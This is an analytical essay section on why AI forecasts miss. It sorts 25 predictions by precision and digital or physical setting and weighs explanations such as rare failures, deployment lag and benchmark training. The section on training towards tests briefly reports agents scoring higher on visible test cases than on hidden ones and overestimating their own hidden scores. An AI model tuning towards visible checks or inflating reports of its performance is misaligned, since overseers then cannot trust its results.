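The tournament had no loose questions, so testing the whole claim requires other predictions. The table sorts 25 predictions from earlier sections. A prediction is *precise* if two strangers could check it and would almost always agree on the result, and *loose* otherwise. It is *physical* if a machine has to move around or handle objects, and *digital* otherwise. "Early" means the barrier fell sooner than forecast, and "disputed" means the answer depends on how one reads the prediction. The table includes only two of Musk's predictions so that his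 don't dominate the physical ones.

| Forecast | Wording | Setting | Barrier fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: chess champion | Precise | Digital | Late |
| McCarthy, 1968: program beats Levy at chess | Precise | Digital | Late |
| Coulom, 2014: program beats a top Go professional | Precise | Digital | Early |
| Researchers, 2016: Angry Birds champion | Precise | Digital | Late |
| Researchers, 2016: match the best Putnam entrants | Precise | Digital | Early |
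| Hypermind, 2021: 50% on MATH | Precise | Digital | Early |
| Superforecasters, 2022: olympiad gold | Precise | Digital | Early |
| Chollet, 2024: 80% on ARC-AGI-1 | Precise | Digital | Early |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Precise | Digital | Late |
| Dostert, 1954: useful machine translation | Loose | Digital | Late |
| Simon, 1957: important new theorem | Loose | Digital | Late |
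| Good, 1962: machines take over the hardest science | Loose | Digital | Late |
| Hinton, 2016: do better than radiologists | Loose | Digital | Disputed |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25: OpenAI raises its rating for biological and similar weapons | Loose | Digital | Early |
| Amodei, 2025: 90% of code | Loose | Digital | Disputed |
| OpenAI, 2025: research intern | Loose | Digital | Disputed |
| Ford, 2016: car with no steering wheel, for ride-hailing | Precise | Physical | Late |
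| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides | Precise | Physical | Late |
| Researchers, 2016: fold laundry like a shop employee | Precise | Physical | Late |
| Researchers, 2016: outrun people over 5 km | Precise | Physical | Early |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | Precise | Physical | Late |
| Brin, 2012: public can use driverless cars | Loose | Physical | Late |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | Loose | Physical | Late |
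| General Motors, 2017: taxis "at scale" | Loose | Physical | Late |
| Brooks, 2018: no door-to-door driverless taxis before 2032 | Loose | Physical | Disputed |

The totals make a two-by-two table:

| | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 5 early, 4 late | 1 early, 4 late |
| Loose | 1 early, 3 late, 3 disputed | 3 late, 1 disputed |

The common claim is that precisely defined barriers fall early and loosely defined ones fall late. Only six of the 14 precise barriers fell early, which contradicts the first half, but six of the seven loose barriers with an undisputed result fell late. If wording made no difference, at least six of the seven early barriers would be precise ones by chance about a fifth of the time. Whether a barrier was physical or digital separates the results slightly better. Seven of the eight undisputed physical barriers fell late, against seven of the 13 digital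 ones, and chance would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time. Both results are weak, and someone else might have picked or sorted the predictions differently.

The date of the forecast matters too. All five forecasts made before 1970 were too optimistic, and all seven barriers that fell earlier than predicted were in forecasts made since 2014. Of the seven precise barriers in digital predictions made since 2014, five fell early. The common claim fits recent benchmarks and contests much better than it fits the whole history of AI.

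### Chess, Angry Birds and running robots

Chess and SWE-bench Verified both had precise definitions of success, yet forecasters were too optimistic about both.

Angry Birds is a more informative exception. It runs entirely on a computer and has a clear score. In July 2019, the contest's organisers, Renz, Ge and colleagues, asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether AI could overtake people that year. *DeepPHY* (2025) reported that the best general model it tested cleared 41% of levels, while non-expert people cleared 65%. On the levels they cleared, several models earned about as many stars as people. The models could aim but were bad at predicting what would collapse, whereas a good player looks for the block whose removal brings down a tower.

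So the important difference may be whether a task depends on predicting how objects will move, not whether it takes place in the physical world. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) describes agents that built structures from simulated blocks. Agents based on some of the strongest language models of March 2026 put some blocks in place but usually didn't learn the skills needed for the hard tasks. Models have improved quickly since then, as their scores on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 showed, so the block-building result may already be out of date. A division between digital and physical tasks also wouldn't explain why Levermore found slow progress in both games and robotics.

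Running is the opposite exception, a physical barrier that fell early. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports a time of 9.39 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58. It adds that the robot that beat the human half-marathon record in April navigated by itself. Photographs in the Associated Press's *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) show one robot crashing into a board after the finish line and people carrying another away on a stretcher. A race record counts only the best run by the best robot, so the other robots' crashes don't affect it, whereas crashes would count against a household robot.

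### Rare failures and slow deployment

Rare failures help explain why driverless cars and household robots arrived later than predicted, while running robots arrived earlier. Benchmarks usually measure the average share of correct answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the most cited measure of AI progress, METR's, tracks the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. A driverless car needs a much higher success rate.

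Rare failures are also slow to measure. Human drivers average one police-recorded crash per 500,000 miles, so a company would have to drive its cars about 1.5 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that they crash no more often than human drivers. By contrast, a laboratory can run all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified each time it changes a model.

Rare failures explain why progress was slow, but they cause forecasting errors only if forecasters underestimate how long the failures take to remove. A forecaster who knew about them could have named a later date. Musk knew about them in 2017 and still named a date that was too early. The same reasoning applies to every other explanation in this section.

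Errors may also depend on whether a prediction required deployment. Prieto suggested that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The table partly supports this, because Ford's, Zimmer's and Musk's precise predictions all required a company to put vehicles into service, while the running record required only one good robot. But researchers were also too optimistic about folding laundry, for which a single laboratory demonstration would have been enough.

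Researchers allow for slow deployment when a question mentions jobs. Sarma and colleagues point out that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date for the full automation of labour 69 years later than their median date for machines that could do every task better than people. The survey's questions about occupations were no vaguer than its questions about tasks.

The best evidence against slow deployment as a general explanation for the errors is that respondents in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* underestimated the leading companies' revenue, which depends on deployment. Selling access to a model over the internet requires no new vehicles, driving permits or household robots, so slow deployment may mainly delay physical products.

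### Training towards popular tests

Companies compete on well-known benchmarks, so their staff work to raise those scores. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to improve results on it. Test questions also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the questions.

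*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, measures how far a visible test can mislead. Agents' finished work scored 18 points higher on the example cases they had received than on hidden ones. For the three strongest models scored in this way, grading on the visible cases would have given 64 instead of 48. When asked to predict their hidden scores, all 14 models guessed too high, by 21 points on average.

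If training towards tests makes barriers fall earlier than predicted, then a test that no big laboratory cares about should fall later than predicted. Angry Birds fits this pattern, since university teams did most of the work on it. SWE-bench Verified does not, because laboratories worked hard on it and scores still fell short of the forecasts. By then, though, forecasters had learned to expect such work, unlike those who predicted MATH scores in 2021. Once forecasters allow for this effect, it no longer makes them too pessimistic, and if they allow too much for it, they become too optimistic.

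*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, goes further and says that forecasts consistently underestimate near-term progress. One of its examples is the sudden jump in FrontierMath scores at the end of 2024. But the AI Digest forecasters who answered around that time predicted the following year's score almost exactly.

Psychology can't be the whole reason for underestimates either, because statistical models also underestimate progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests into one scale and extended the trend. This method would have underestimated progress over the previous year, and by even more if it included data from before 2023, because progress had sped up.

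### The speaker's interest and the length of the forecast

People promoting a product or a research programme have reasons to predict early dates. Of the 14 precise predictions, six came from people building or championing AI systems: Simon, McCarthy, Coulom, Ford, Zimmer and Musk. All but Coulom's were too optimistic. Of the eight from surveys, tournaments and outside commentators, five were too pessimistic.

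Whether forecasters had something to sell predicts their errors about as well as whether the task was digital or physical. The two overlap, because most predictions about cars came from people who sell cars or rides. The 2016 survey helps a little to separate them, since its respondents had nothing to sell. Outcomes are known for 11 of its tasks. AI achieved six of the eight digital tasks earlier than predicted, and one of the three physical tasks. The difference between digital and physical tasks therefore seems to hold among disinterested forecasters, though three physical tasks are very few.

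Prieto found no sign that the length of a forecast affected its accuracy, which was about the same for questions that closed less than a year before their answers came in and for those that closed about two years before. But that is a narrow range, and he didn't test whether forecasts were too early or too late. The 2016 survey covers much longer periods. Of the four tasks that researchers expected AI to achieve within six years, only poker was achieved earlier than expected, compared with six of the seven that they expected to take more than eight years.

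Part of that contrast is unavoidable, because a task forecast for 2050 cannot be late yet. Without the three tasks forecast for after 2026, three out of four tasks came early in one group and one out of four in the other, which is too few tasks to prove anything.

Random error would produce the same pattern. The shortest forecasts in any list tend to include those that were too short by chance, so in a collection of bold predictions, barriers would tend to fall later than predicted even if every barrier were precisely defined.

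### Loose barriers and friendly judges

Defining a barrier loosely can help a prediction come true, although the common claim is that loosely defined barriers fall later than predicted. Simon and OpenAI both judged their own loose predictions to be correct, when a stricter judge would have marked them late or still unmet. The direction of error on a loose prediction therefore depends on who judges it.

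A loosely defined barrier can hardly ever be counted as having fallen early, because people don't agree on when it fell. The one loose barrier in the table that did fall early could be dated only because OpenAI ruled on it. Under OpenAI's rules, a model would get a "high" rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons if it could help an expert develop a novel threat, or if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to somebody with basic training. Epoch AI found that many respondents thought a truly novel threat unlikely, and they were apparently right. But the condition about basic training was enough for OpenAI to raise the rating, which respondents had given a 30% chance of happening.

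Some predictors judge their own forecasts strictly. Brundage had given a 60% chance to progress in the video game StarCraft through deep learning. He marked the forecast false, but noted that it had come true on a somewhat plausible reading. His Brier penalty was therefore 0.36 instead of 0.16.

Honest judges can also be mistaken. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If someone had predicted that AI would speed up these programmers and then asked them whether it had, they would have wrongly said yes.

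Precise wording reduces the gap between strict and lenient readings but does not eliminate it. Hinton's lateness ratio is at least three times as high on the strict reading as on the lenient one. For the more precise forecast about Humanity's Last Exam, the strict ratio is still more than twice the lenient one. Every scorer has given Simon's chess prediction nearly the same ratio.

### What data would separate these explanations

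The table is too small to distinguish between them. If 50% of one kind of barrier fell early and 70% of another, a study would need about 90 predictions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the predictions depended on one another.

The cleanest test of whether precision affects errors would ask about each task in two ways. Half the forecasters, chosen at random, would predict when "robots will be able to do the laundry", and the other half when a robot will fold twenty garments in fifteen minutes. The organisers would name independent judges in advance to rule on both. Both groups would be forecasting the same technology, and only the wording would differ.

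Other comparisons would test the rival explanations:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | The same digital task at 50% and at 99.9% reliability | Forecasts are too optimistic only for 99.9% |
| Slow deployment | First demonstration and first wide use of the same product | Only the forecast of wide use is too optimistic |
| Training towards tests | A popular benchmark and a hidden one covering the same skill | Only the popular benchmark falls early |
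| Speaker's interest | The same question put to a company's staff and to outsiders | The staff name earlier dates, and miss them by more |
| Length of forecast | Many tasks, with a spread of forecast dates and a long wait | Short forecasts are late and long ones early, whatever the wording |

Some of this evidence will come from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which invited people to predict benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up work. The answers will be due at the end of December 2026. They will allow another comparison between kinds of quantity, as in the Metaculus tournament, but none of the four concerns robots. The standing expert panel described by Murphy and colleagues also collects written reasons, which totaled more than 460,000 words in its first three rounds. Analysts could use these to check what each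 forecaster thought a question meant.

Uplift will be the hardest to score. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that hardly anyone has measured it directly and that most of the evidence is people's own impressions. Benchmark data have gaps too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast when AI would reach particular milestones but became an audit of the evidence. It found that researchers could seldom link a system's scores to the computing power behind it, that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the same scale, and that many data points came from a few sources.
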